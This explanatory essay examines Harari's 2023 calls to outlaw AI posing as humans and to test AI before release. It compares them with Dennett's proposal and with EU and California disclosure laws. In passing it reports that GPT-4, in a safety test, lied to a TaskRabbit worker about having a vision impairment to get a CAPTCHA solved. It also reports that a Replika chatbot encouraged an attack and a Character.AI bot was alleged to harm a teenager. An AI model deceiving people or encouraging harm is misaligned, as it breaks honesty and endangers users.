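# Harari's 2023 proposals to ban AI posing as humans and to regulate AI before release

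## What did Harari ask for in 2023, and why?

In 2023 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari asked governments for two rules on artificial intelligence. The first, a disclosure duty, would make it a legal requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The second, a pre-release check, would require a powerful AI system to pass a safety test before a company could offer it to the public. His argument for both was that democracy is a conversation, which breaks down once people cannot tell whether a person or a machine is speaking.

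Harari lectures at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and became famous through *Sapiens: A Brief History of Humankind*, which the IMF (2024) describes as an international phenomenon available in nearly 40 languages. He speaks about AI as a historian and philosopher, and he has said that the job of historians and philosophers is to point out its dangers, because its developers talk enough about the benefits.

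OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022, and Microsoft and Google were soon racing to offer tools of their own. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, called far more capable. Harari began his campaign ten days later with his first essay.

### The occasions

- 24 March, *The New York Times*: Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, compared AI with new medicines and laboratory viruses and asked world leaders to buy time. (Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit.) They proposed no specific law.
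- 29 March, the pause letter: a press release that the Australian news agency AAP carried lists Harari among the main signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a call for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 28 April, *The Economist*: Harari, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, made both demands explicit for the first time in this series.
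- 29 April, Montreux: Harari, in *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a keynote at the Frontiers Forum, gave the argument at full length and then took questions on how regulation could work.
- 19 May, Lisbon: at an event of the Fundação Francisco Manuel dos Santos, Harari proposed outlawing the counterfeiting of humans as states outlaw the counterfeiting of money, a comparison that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was making in print the same month.
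- 24 May, Montréal: in a discussion with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future* summarises, he suggested that people sign up for social media in person and on paper, to keep bots out.
- 6 July, Geneva: at the United Nations' AI for Good summit he added prison terms, and Mollman (2023), in *Tech execs should face ‘20 years in jail’*, reported his clarification that the offence would be passing off, meaning the presentation of an AI as a human, and not the building of humanlike bots.
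- 12 September, London: at the CogX festival, according to Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, he named three practical steps: no freedom of speech for bots, no AI masquerading as human, and a tax on large AI investments to pay for regulation.

Harari's emphasis shifted later that autumn. He co-authored a paper, first posted in October 2023, that went further than his talks. In the version that *Science* published, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) calls on governments to be ready to halt the development of dangerous systems as well as their deployment. In November 2023, Harari told The Guardian that the main effort should go into regulators who can react quickly, since nobody can predict every danger and legislate against it in advance.

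### The argument of the Montreux talk

Harari opened in Montreux by arguing that AI can threaten civilisation without being conscious or moving around the physical world like the robots of science fiction. It only needs command of language, because people create and maintain institutions through language. People created human rights, which are not in our DNA, by telling stories and writing laws. More than 90% of money is electronic information rather than banknotes, and its value depends on what bankers and finance ministers tell everyone else about it. Religions and nations work in the same way. Language is therefore, in Harari's view, the operating system of every human culture, and anything that handles language well can reach all the institutions that depend on it.

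Harari also said that AI had already surpassed the average human in its mastery of language. That was a bold claim about the chatbots of April 2023, and it has held up well. He thought AI was fundamentally different from earlier media because it can write a new book, while a printing press copies one that a person wrote.

Harari argued that AI's fluency lets it influence people in two ways. The first is through argument. Someone who debates abortion or the war in Ukraine with a hidden bot is wasting effort, because the bot has no political views to change, and each exchange helps it tailor its messages to that person. The second is through emotional attachment, which an AI can inspire without having feelings itself. Harari's example was Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he claimed publicly in June 2022 that the chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari thought the claim was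 most probably false, but was more interested in the fact that Lemoine risked a lucrative job for a chatbot. He asked what else AI could induce people to do if it could induce them to do that.

In Harari's account, one person dictates in a dictatorship, while in a democracy many people use language to discuss what to do. If they cannot tell humans from AI, the discussion loses its meaning and democracy ends. The damage would be hard to undo, because people could no longer hold the public conversation they need to agree on rules for AI. An authoritarian state might still be able to impose rules at that stage, but a democracy could not, so it has to regulate early.

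### Two demands on separate foundations

Harari presented the two demands together, but they rest on different parts of this argument. The disclosure duty depends on the claim that conversation fails when people cannot tell who is speaking. For this to happen, AI only has to be fluent enough to pass as a person. It need not be more persuasive than a person or dangerous in any other way.

Harari's argument for pre-release checks rests on AI's ability to persuade people and make them attached to it, and on two further claims in the talk. He said that developers do not know everything their systems can do, and that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, can help to produce a more powerful version of itself. The Lemoine case shows how the two demands differ. Lemoine worked on LaMDA and knew that it was a Google program, so a label would have told him nothing new. Nor would a label tell users anything new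 about the AI "oracle" that Harari expected people to consult in place of newspapers and search engines. They would already know it was an AI, and the danger he saw lay in their dependence on it and in the power of whoever controls it.

Harari's one piece of historical evidence also supports testing a technology before putting it into public use, if it supports anything. Social media companies used simple AI to choose which human posts people saw, and he blamed those algorithms for polarisation and for Americans' inability to agree on who had won the last election. Whether or not he was right about the cause, nobody had mistaken a news feed for a person, so the example isn't evidence for banning AI that poses as human.

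A pre-release check examines a system before people can use it to pose as humans. A model that passed every safety test could still be used to run ten thousand accounts under human names. A government could therefore reject either proposal and keep the other. There would still be reasons to test powerful models if hidden bots influenced almost nobody, and people might still have a right to know when they are talking to an AI even if regulators never learned to test models properly.

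### Why disclosure is the "first regulation"

In the *Economist* essay, Harari called safety checks the "first crucial step" and disclosure the "first regulation". An answer he gave after the Montreux talk helps explain how the two fit together. Asked how anyone could regulate a technology that people can train in a basement, he replied that the most powerful systems still took a great deal of computing power and money, and that to understand what rules are needed "we first need time". Holding back releases would provide that time. Governments can write the disclosure rule without waiting, because its purpose is to protect the discussion in which they would settle all the other rules.

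Harari also considered the ban on AI posing as humans simple. He said that whether a platform may silence a former president is a very complicated question, but that bots have no freedom of expression. He thought the ban could work without a treaty. Rules on powerful AI run into an arms race, in which each country fears being the only one to slow down, but the EU or the United States could require AI to identify itself and benefit even if an authoritarian state refused.

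This last point is sound about adoption, because a country gives up very little by requiring labels and its citizens benefit from every operator who complies. A country acting alone will find it harder to protect them, because the operator of a false account may be abroad. The basement objection also has more force here, because an operator can pretend to be somebody's neighbour without the most powerful model, which may take a large company to train.

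### The worry about dictatorships

In both essays and in the talk, Harari addressed the objection that if some countries slow AI down, less scrupulous rivals will not. He answered that unregulated deployment would put democracies at a disadvantage, because it would cause social chaos, which authoritarian regimes can contain more easily than open societies that depend on free conversation. In the *New York Times*, he and his co-authors wrote that releasing uncontrolled AI into society could be the reason the West loses to China. In Montréal he added that only democracies have the checks and balances to find and correct their mistakes, so if democracies collapsed, the world would also be worse at governing AI.

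Harari's reply about chaos works for only one kind of falling behind. People who raise the worry usually mean military and economic strength, which depends on what a country can build. Harari could say that his proposal does not affect this, and in Geneva he more or less did. The Sociable's *While we are learning to use AI* (2023) quotes him as wanting to slow down deployment, "not development", since an arms-race mentality makes development very hard to stop. Laboratories could continue their research behind closed doors. But the pause letter, which he had signed, was about training, and a halt to training does delay a country against a rival that keeps going. His reply does not cover that case. He also offered no evidence that dictatorships cope better with floods of fake speech. That claim is plausible for a state that already controls its media, but less so for one whose rulers need accurate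 reports of what people think.

### From hidden bots to the end of democracy

Harari's argument most needs support where it moves from some speakers being undetected bots to the end of democracy. He stated this step almost as a definition, saying that if he is talking with someone and cannot tell whether it is a human or an AI, that is the end of democracy. One such conversation would not end democracy. For democracy to collapse, hidden bots would have to change what large numbers of citizens believe, or suspicion of bots would have to stop citizens trusting one another. In both cases, people would also need to have nowhere else to talk.

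Harari's own comparison with money counts against such a quick collapse. Forged notes circulate in every major currency, and shops still take cash. Forgery ruins a currency when forged notes are so common and so hard to spot that people start refusing notes in general. The danger from fake humans (Harari's term for AIs presented to others as real people) therefore depends on how many there are and how easily people can detect them, and in 2023 he gave no estimate of either. Not knowing who is speaking doesn't by itself cause such a collapse either. Citizens have long argued with anonymous strangers, and some dissidents and whistleblowers can speak safely only because they are anonymous.

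The record of online persuasion before generative AI is not very frightening. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed operation, ran false accounts on Twitter by hand. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) note that one percent of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They warn against taking much comfort from this, because the agency also aimed to spread distrust and because human staff are slower and more expensive than AI.

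The same paper contains a better argument than Harari's for the step he needs. Schroeder and colleagues describe "swarms" of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, pursue a shared goal in varying words, and adapt to replies. They stress the danger of false consensus. People judge a view partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is reasonable only while those others are independent of one another. A single operator with a thousand convincing accounts makes a view seem more widely held than it is, even if no account ever wins an argument. It therefore matters whether a speaker is human, because an operator can add as many apparent voices as he likes, while a person speaking for himself adds only one. The claim about conversation alone does not explain this. The argument also exposes a limit of the disclosure duty, because hired humans with false accounts can create the same false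 consensus.

Even so, Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on platforms that reward engagement over authenticity, and that people may adapt by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. In *The Economist*, Harari had told readers to think of the 2024 American election. Deepfakes appeared in that campaign and in those of Taiwan, India and Indonesia, but the elections still took place. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, which examines Mali and Ethiopia, still described the full capabilities of such swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

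Harari's fear about trust has more evidence behind it. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) examined websites, X posts and emails from a pool of 12,977 candidates for American office between 2023 and 2025. They found that detectable AI-generated content rose significantly and that campaigns often did not disclose it. They also cite research finding that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and media generally than to change how people feel about a particular candidate. That is close to the mechanism Harari had in mind, but campaign material written with AI differs from a bot posing as a voter, and an erosion of trust is less severe than a collapse.

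*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that an AI bot brought in a wider range of arguments even when people knew it was a bot. This finding fits Harari's proposal, which would allow labelled bots to take part, better than it fits his more sweeping remarks about AI and language.

The claim that democracies will soon be unable to regulate AI is much weaker if hidden bots degrade public conversation without ending it. Gueorguieva and colleagues count twenty-six American states that passed laws between 2019 and 2025 prohibiting deceptive AI content in elections or requiring its disclosure. The laws may not be doing much, since candidates in those states did not, overall, use measurably less AI content than candidates elsewhere. But legislatures could still debate and pass them years after the tools arrived, and can amend them. No legislature has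 yet had to legislate among the billions of fake people that Harari described in Geneva.

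## What would a ban on fake humans forbid, and how does it differ from Dennett's?

In Geneva in July 2023, Harari proposed making it a crime to present an AI to the public as a real person. Building bots that talk like humans would stay legal, but "you're not allowed to pass them in public as real people", as Mollman quotes him. He thought an AI doctor, for example, could be extremely helpful as long as patients knew very clearly that it wasn't human.

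Platforms would also be liable if they allowed fake humans "without taking effective countermeasures". He conceded that "maybe we don't execute you", but proposed 20 years in jail for either offence. He expected the threat to make technology companies quickly find ways to keep fake people out.

According to the Guardian's report of the speech, the creators of such bots would face punishment, which could include an engineer who built a humanlike bot but never deceived anyone. The wording in Mollman's report excludes that engineer, and it is the better guide to Harari's proposal because it is his own and fits the example of the doctor.

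Harari made the proposal on stage, not in a draft statute, so he left much of it undefined. One difficulty is deciding whether an AI that never claims to be human can still be passing itself off as one. *Regulating Bot Speech*, by the legal scholars Lamo and Calo (2019), describes how Google's Duplex, a phone assistant from 2018, could ring a hairdresser and book an appointment in a voice with "ums" and pauses. Duplex did not have to claim to be human, because the receptionist would assume so. Harari's doctor example suggests that keeping quiet would count as passing off, which makes his ban a duty to disclose, enforced by prison. He did not explain what an effective countermeasure is, or whether a platform's managers would have to know about the bots before a court could jail them. A legislature would have to settle both questions, given the 20-year prison term.

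### Dennett's essay

Daniel Dennett had published his own proposal, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, in *The Atlantic* on 16 May, about seven weeks earlier (Dennett, 2023). He began with counterfeit money, writing that societies have always treated counterfeiting as a very serious crime, sometimes a capital one, because it undermines the trust they depend on. He wrote that AI now lets anyone make counterfeit people, who can pass for real online, and called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

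Dennett's explanation of why people are so easy to fool comes from his earlier philosophy. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, without knowing anything about the program. The stance works extremely well on human beings and hardly at all on thermostats. Dennett worried that people automatically adopt it towards anything that talks sensibly, and that even experts find this almost impossible to resist.

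Dennett thought that whoever owns the counterfeit people could use this reflex to hold our attention, play on our fears and talk us into policies that make us even easier to manipulate. He also thought we might stop paying attention and become passive. He added that these systems, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. The philosopher John Danaher, who reconstructs the argument on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, finds it hard to say exactly what Dennett fears losing, since the essay moves between trust, freedom, democracy and civilisation.

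Some readers thought Dennett couldn't consistently call chatbots "counterfeit" people, since his philosophy seems to imply that a chatbot has beliefs if it is useful to treat it as having them. Commenters in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* replied, in substance and I think correctly, that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. Two systems could be equally predictable from the intentional stance while only one of them was conscious. Danaher agrees, and adds that an army of artificial people under one owner's control would be dangerous even if each of them really were a person.

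Dennett quoted Harari's demand that AI disclose that it is AI, and proposed a way to carry it out. AI companies would put a watermark (a hidden pattern that software can detect) into what their systems produce, modelled on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes that copying machines recognise. Makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that interrupts a fake message with a warning. Dennett wanted "horrific penalties" for disabling watermarks or passing on technology without them. He also wanted strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if nobody proves negligence or bad intent. He extended this liability to misuse of "the products of their products".

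| | Harari in Geneva | Dennett in *The Atlantic* |
|---|---|---|
| Act forbidden | Presenting an AI in public as a real person; allowing fake humans on a platform without effective countermeasures | Making counterfeit people; passing them along; disabling watermarks |
| Who is liable | Whoever does the passing off, and platforms | Makers and distributors, including for later misuse of their products |
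| Penalty | 20 years in jail | "Horrific penalties" and strict liability |
| Means of enforcement | Platforms find their own methods, under threat of jail | Watermarks that ordinary devices detect |
| Reason given | Trust collapses, and free society with it, if people cannot tell who is human | People cannot help treating fluent machines as persons, so the machines' owners can control them |

The largest difference seems to be over whether to forbid making fake humans. In a test case that Danaher recalls, Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel trained a chatbot, DigiDan, on Dennett's writings, using GPT-3. They put ten philosophical questions to DigiDan and Dennett, then asked experts on Dennett to tell the answers apart. The experts did better than chance but sometimes mistook DigiDan's answers for Dennett's. Danaher suspects that this experience contributed to Dennett's alarm.

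Harari's rule would allow DigiDan unless somebody published its answers as Dennett's. Dennett's rule would also allow a watermarked DigiDan if "counterfeit" means "unmarked", which is the more natural reading. Read literally, his rule would make building DigiDan a crime even with a watermark, but then there would be little use for the watermarks he proposes, because the things they are meant to label would already be illegal.

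If so, Harari and Dennett would allow much the same products and disagree mainly about who has to act. Dennett would require the company that makes the system to act before anyone has used it to deceive. This helps when the operator of a false account is anonymous or abroad, because a court can usually find the AI company. But developers would be held responsible for what strangers do with their models, which could make it very risky to release a model for others to build on.

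### How far does the comparison with money go?

Both proposals base their severity on the law against counterfeiting, but the history of that law supports them less than it seems to. Eric Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, doubts that forged money did society much harm. It harmed the sovereign, who insisted on collecting taxes in the currency he used to pay salaries. In many periods, counterfeits even helped trade when gold and silver were short. States dropped the death penalty for forgery once sovereignty had shifted towards parliaments in the nineteenth century. In a comment on the post, Tim Worstall distinguishes base-metal coins, which destroy confidence, from good coins struck outside the royal mint, which only cost the king his fee. English law punished both harshly.

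Schliesser may take the first kind too lightly, though he does mention inflation as a harm. But his history weakens the argument that old penalties justify new ones. If kings hanged forgers largely to protect their revenue, we can learn little from the hangings about how much trust a society needs or how it should protect that trust.

Dennett's comparison with banknotes also makes his proposal sound easier to enforce than it is. The EURion pattern is on the genuine note, so a forger has to defeat it. Dennett's watermark would be on the fake, so someone making a counterfeit person only has to leave it out or remove it. A closer equivalent to the EURion pattern would be a mark on genuine people. The next section covers how hard it is in practice to omit or remove the watermark.

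That equivalent leads to Schliesser's main worry. He takes the danger seriously and wants legislators to start hearing experts, but he thinks fear of deception could push governments into building a surveillance society to make sure nobody mistakes a machine for a person. Checking whether an account holder is human may mean finding out who they are, whereas a shopkeeper can check a banknote without learning anything about the customer.

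Other critics say that AI adds little. The philosopher Tim Sommers objected that the harms Dennett described don't require advanced AI, and a commenter on Schliesser's post pointed out that fraudsters already manipulate lonely people on dating apps. They are right about individual deceptions but overlook what Danaher regards as new, that AI gives its owner more control than an army of human helpers and can grow much larger.

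Danaher's own criticism is about whose interests the ban would serve. He cites early studies in which generative AI raised the productivity of less skilled workers most and that of highly skilled workers little or not at all. Well-educated people may therefore dislike these systems partly because they erode their advantage, much as kings disliked private mints. He offers this as speculation about motive and adds that the effect may not last, that the companies that own the systems may gain most, and that Dennett's fears about manipulation stand regardless. I don't think this criticism applies to Harari's version, because a novice who uses AI to write as well as a graduate isn't presenting a machine as a person, and labelled tools would remain as available as before.

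### Do bots have free speech, or do their owners?

Harari (2024), in *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, answered the charge of censorship by writing that only people have a right to free speech, which "should be reserved for humans, not bots". The objection remains even if one accepts this, because the law would apply to the person who runs the bot. That person has rights, and so do the people who want to read what the bot produces.

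Lamo and Calo examine this under the First Amendment, which limits how American governments may regulate speech. They agree with most scholars that it probably covers automated speech. A program is a medium, like a book, and it has an author even if she cannot predict what her bot will post. Readers can also assert a right to receive speech, even from a speaker who has no rights.

A disclosure duty could still be constitutional, because it removes no speech and only requires the operator to state a fact. American courts let governments compel such statements for a good enough reason, as with nutrition labels and the attribution of election advertisements. Lamo and Calo therefore think that a labeling requirement for sales bots or electioneering bots could well be upheld, but they doubt that a government could justify the rule Harari wants, which would cover every bot in every setting.

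Art is their clearest counterexample. An account called @MagicRealismBot posted story ideas and might or might not have been automated. An artist may want to leave readers guessing, and it is hard to see what public interest requires an answer. They also note that many harms come from the number of bots. A thousand openly labelled bots can still inflate a politician's following or flood a hashtag, so a label may not achieve what the legislature wanted. Platforms could reduce that problem by excluding labelled accounts from their counts, but this goes beyond disclosure.

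The more serious difficulty is that the ban could be enforced against real people. If a platform or an official accuses someone of being a bot, that person has to prove otherwise, and the obvious way is to give their name. American law strongly protects anonymous speech. In 1960 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring names and addresses on handbills, and in 1995 it struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign literature. An accused dissident would lose that protection unless they could prove they were human without revealing who they were.

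Harari's penalty makes this worse. A manager who faces 20 years in prison for tolerating a fake human, and nothing for deleting a real one, will delete doubtful accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* similarly warns that careless labelling rules could silence less powerful communities and take down lawful human speech. But in a shorter article for BuzzFeed News, Calo and Lamo suggest that government might do better to hold platforms accountable for doing too little than to require blanket disclosure. This puts them closer to Harari than his remark about bots' rights would suggest. A fine for persistent negligence would also be much easier to defend than prison.

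An American court took up part of the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, alleging that a chatbot had caused her 14-year-old son to kill himself. According to Mintz (2025), the company replied that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", because the defendants had not explained why words a language model strings together are speech.

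The ruling seems to support Harari's view, but only provisionally. The Free Speech Center reports that the judge limited her conclusion to "this stage" and let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, which is the same argument about audiences. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling a mistake, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech group FIRE, describes the judge's analysis as cursory. According to Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, the parties have reportedly settled, so no higher court will review her reasoning in this case. In any event, the family was suing over the effects of a product that openly offered AI characters. A court could hold that chatbot output is fully protected speech and still uphold a requirement to label it.

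### Earlier versions of the rule

In the 2024 essay, Harari wrote that nobody had bothered to outlaw fake humans before the rise of AI because nobody could make them. The history is a little different. In 2017 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed that an AI system "must clearly disclose that it is not human". This was one of three rules in his *New York Times* essay *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, which The Community Voice reprinted. California passed a narrower law for sales and election bots in 2018.

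In *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, Etzioni restated his rule, applied it to Twitter bots and poker bots, and cited T. Walsh's 2016 article *Turing's Red Flag*. He also recommended regulating AI applications but not research. Harari later made a similar distinction between deployment and development.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale came closer to Dennett's language. The second of the four laws in his book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) is that robotic systems and AI "should not counterfeit humanity", as he put it in the interview *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity* (Selinger and Pasquale, 2021). He told Commonweal that he wanted to ban AI that counterfeits "certain human qualities". Such a ban could go further than requiring a label, since a machine might imitate affection while labelled as a machine. Pasquale's first law is that AI should complement professionals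 and not replace them, so Harari's AI doctor could break it even if it were clearly identified as AI.

Harari's addition was therefore mostly the criminal penalty, along with an audience far larger than a law professor's.

### From fake humans to legal persons

By September 2024 Harari was calling on democracies to ban "counterfeit humans", nearly Dennett's phrase. He also had better examples than in 2023, including a test of GPT-4 by OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center. The model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the visual puzzle websites use to keep bots out, so it contacted a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

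That is a plain case of passing off, though the model produced the lie itself. A ban would still have to make the operator responsible. Etzioni had addressed this in 2017 with his rule that "My A.I. did it" is no excuse.

Harari's other new case fits the ban less well. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with Sarai, a chatbot "girlfriend" from Replika, an app that sells AI companions, and Sarai had encouraged him. As with Lemoine, the problem was attachment to the chatbot, and labeling it as an AI would probably have changed little.

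Since then Harari has turned from how AIs present themselves to their legal standing. At Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to hold property and file lawsuits. He said AIs had already been "persons on social media" for more than a decade. In an interview there he called for a global ban on such recognition. Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood* replies that he offers no alternative. Legal personality exists to spread liability across a group of people, and an AI is not a group of people. But courts will still need a way to deal with systems that act on their own.

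The dispute became practical in June, when Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promoted "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*. Harari answered in the same newspaper, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari*. In the version published in Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, he warned that such companies could own property, hire workers, sue people and make political donations. Milei replied that legal status would make AI-run firms easier to regulate, according to Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, lists several organisations that have argued for some form of AI personhood for years.

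Milei is right that a state can fine or dissolve a registered company more easily than a program with no legal existence. But the Geneva proposal depends on the threat of prison, and a firm without human managers might have no one to jail. Personhood could also weaken Harari's answer on free speech. American courts already recognise speech rights for corporations, so an AI-run company with full corporate status could claim them in its own name.

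In August 2026 Harari gave another reason for acting early. He said on a podcast from *The Economist*, described in Ifeng's *Author of Sapiens: We Should Resist Granting AI Rights Now* (2026), that AIs, unlike animals, could argue very persuasively for their own rights. He thought AI companions that spend hours a day with their users would be especially good at this.

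## Can disclosure be enforced, and does it protect people?

### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

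The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, did not delay the duty to inform people. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. National authorities handle most of the enforcement.

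The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) answer some of the questions that Harari left open in Geneva. They aren't binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the program an "assistant". The system has to disclose what it is whenever someone asks. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, must reveal that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. This would apply to a program like Duplex when it phones a hairdresser. The Commission lists social-media bots among the systems covered. A system can skip disclosure on the grounds that it is obviously an AI only if an average member of its likely audience would have almost no doubt about it.

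Article 50 is narrower than what Harari asked for. He wanted to punish whoever presents an AI as a person, and any platform that lets them. Article 50 puts the duty to inform on the system's provider, which is closer to Dennett's approach, and breaches don't carry prison sentences. A platform that only carries other people's posts is not liable under the AI Act, though other EU law may still apply to it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the duties on users, even if they post a deepfake on social media. The duty to inform also doesn't cover someone who copies a chatbot's replies into a conversation under their own name, because the AI isn't talking to the other person directly. Police may use undercover bots where a law authorises them.

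California acted much earlier. Its governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) in September 2018, and the law took effect on 1 July 2019. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, called it the first such regulation in the United States. The law is an exception to Harari's later remark that nobody had bothered to outlaw fake humans.

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, using a bot is unlawful only if the operator intends to mislead people about its artificial identity, does so to knowingly deceive them about the message's content, and wants to bring about a sale or influence a vote in an election. A bot that posed as a lonely widower without seeking a sale or a vote would be legal under this law. A bot with a human name that described its product accurately would apparently be legal too.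 A prosecutor could use the law against Harari's hidden bot in an argument about abortion only by tying the bot to an election and proving what its operator intended. In June 2025 the state Assembly passed a bill to amend the law, but a committee held it that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

California's second law covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Its main rule, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, is that the operator must give clear notice that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, users whom the operator knows to be minors must also be reminded at least every three hours to take a break and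 that the chatbot is not human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the statute does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and that companies may prefer to disclose anyway, given the risk of civil claims. The law requires no proof of intent to deceive, but it covers only companion chatbots.

### Can people tell without a label?

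These laws would hardly matter if people could easily spot an AI. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each participant chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI at the same time, then had to decide which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular humanlike character, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

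UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an account of the published study, reports that GPT-4.5's share fell to 36% without those instructions. The instructions also raised the share for LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, from 38% to 56%. Participants chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, about 23% of the time. The models passed as human by making mistakes and joking like people, which they had to be instructed to do. This matters for the law because a company's customer-service bot may be recognizable as AI if nobody has tried to disguise it, but anyone who wants to pass off an AI as a person can write the instructions in a few minutes.

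Participants in this test also had advantages that ordinary users lack. They knew that one of the two was a machine and could question both side by side, whereas someone reading replies on social media usually isn't looking for a bot. On the other hand, the conversations lasted only five minutes, and a neighbour or colleague can check facts that a stranger can't. The models also passed in a version with 15-minute conversations. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to help much. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the conversations to test AI models as judges, notes that the original study found no consistent link between participants' accuracy and their age, knowledge of language models or use of chatbots.

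Newer results support the same conclusion, at least for text. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers ran the test in Finnish, expecting the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that speakers of smaller languages are safer. An earlier and much larger experiment was a little more encouraging. According to *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot, and identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall and 60% of games against bots.

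### Does it help to tell them?

A label can aim to tell people who is speaking or to make them harder to persuade, and it may achieve one without the other. Article 50 clearly serves the first aim, but much of what worried Harari was persuasion, including intimate chatbots talking their users into things.

Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested the second aim in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed Americans AI-written messages about policy proposals, telling some readers that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and a third group nothing. Readers mostly believed the labels, but the labels didn't significantly change how much the messages shifted their opinions. This result counts against the idea that people will discount an argument once they know a machine wrote it, but the experiment used single messages, so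 it doesn't show what a label does in a long conversation or a friendship.

That may not be a failure, because a good reason for closing a bridge is just as good when it is labelled as coming from an AI. Labels are more useful against the false consensus that Schroeder and colleagues feared. A reader who notices that the calls for closure come from labelled bots has no reason to think the neighbours agree, even if each message is as persuasive as before.

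The case for labels is weaker for companion chatbots because people who download a companion app, like Lemoine, generally know that they are talking to an AI. Legislators have responded by requiring reminders, as in California's three-hour rule for minors. The European Commission thinks that a single notice is usually enough, but that periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where users may form emotional attachments. It also warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often. A reminder might still help a child who has begun to wonder whether the companion is real. For an adult who knows it is not, the prompt to take a break could matter more than the accompanying statement, because it interrupts the conversation. To find out whether reminders work, researchers would have to measure attachment or hours of use, which the law can change far less easily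 than users' awareness that the companion is an AI.

### Marking what machines write

Honest companies will label their bots, so the difficulty is catching operators who don't. One of the two ways to try is to mark whatever AI produces, as Dennett proposed with his comparison to banknotes.

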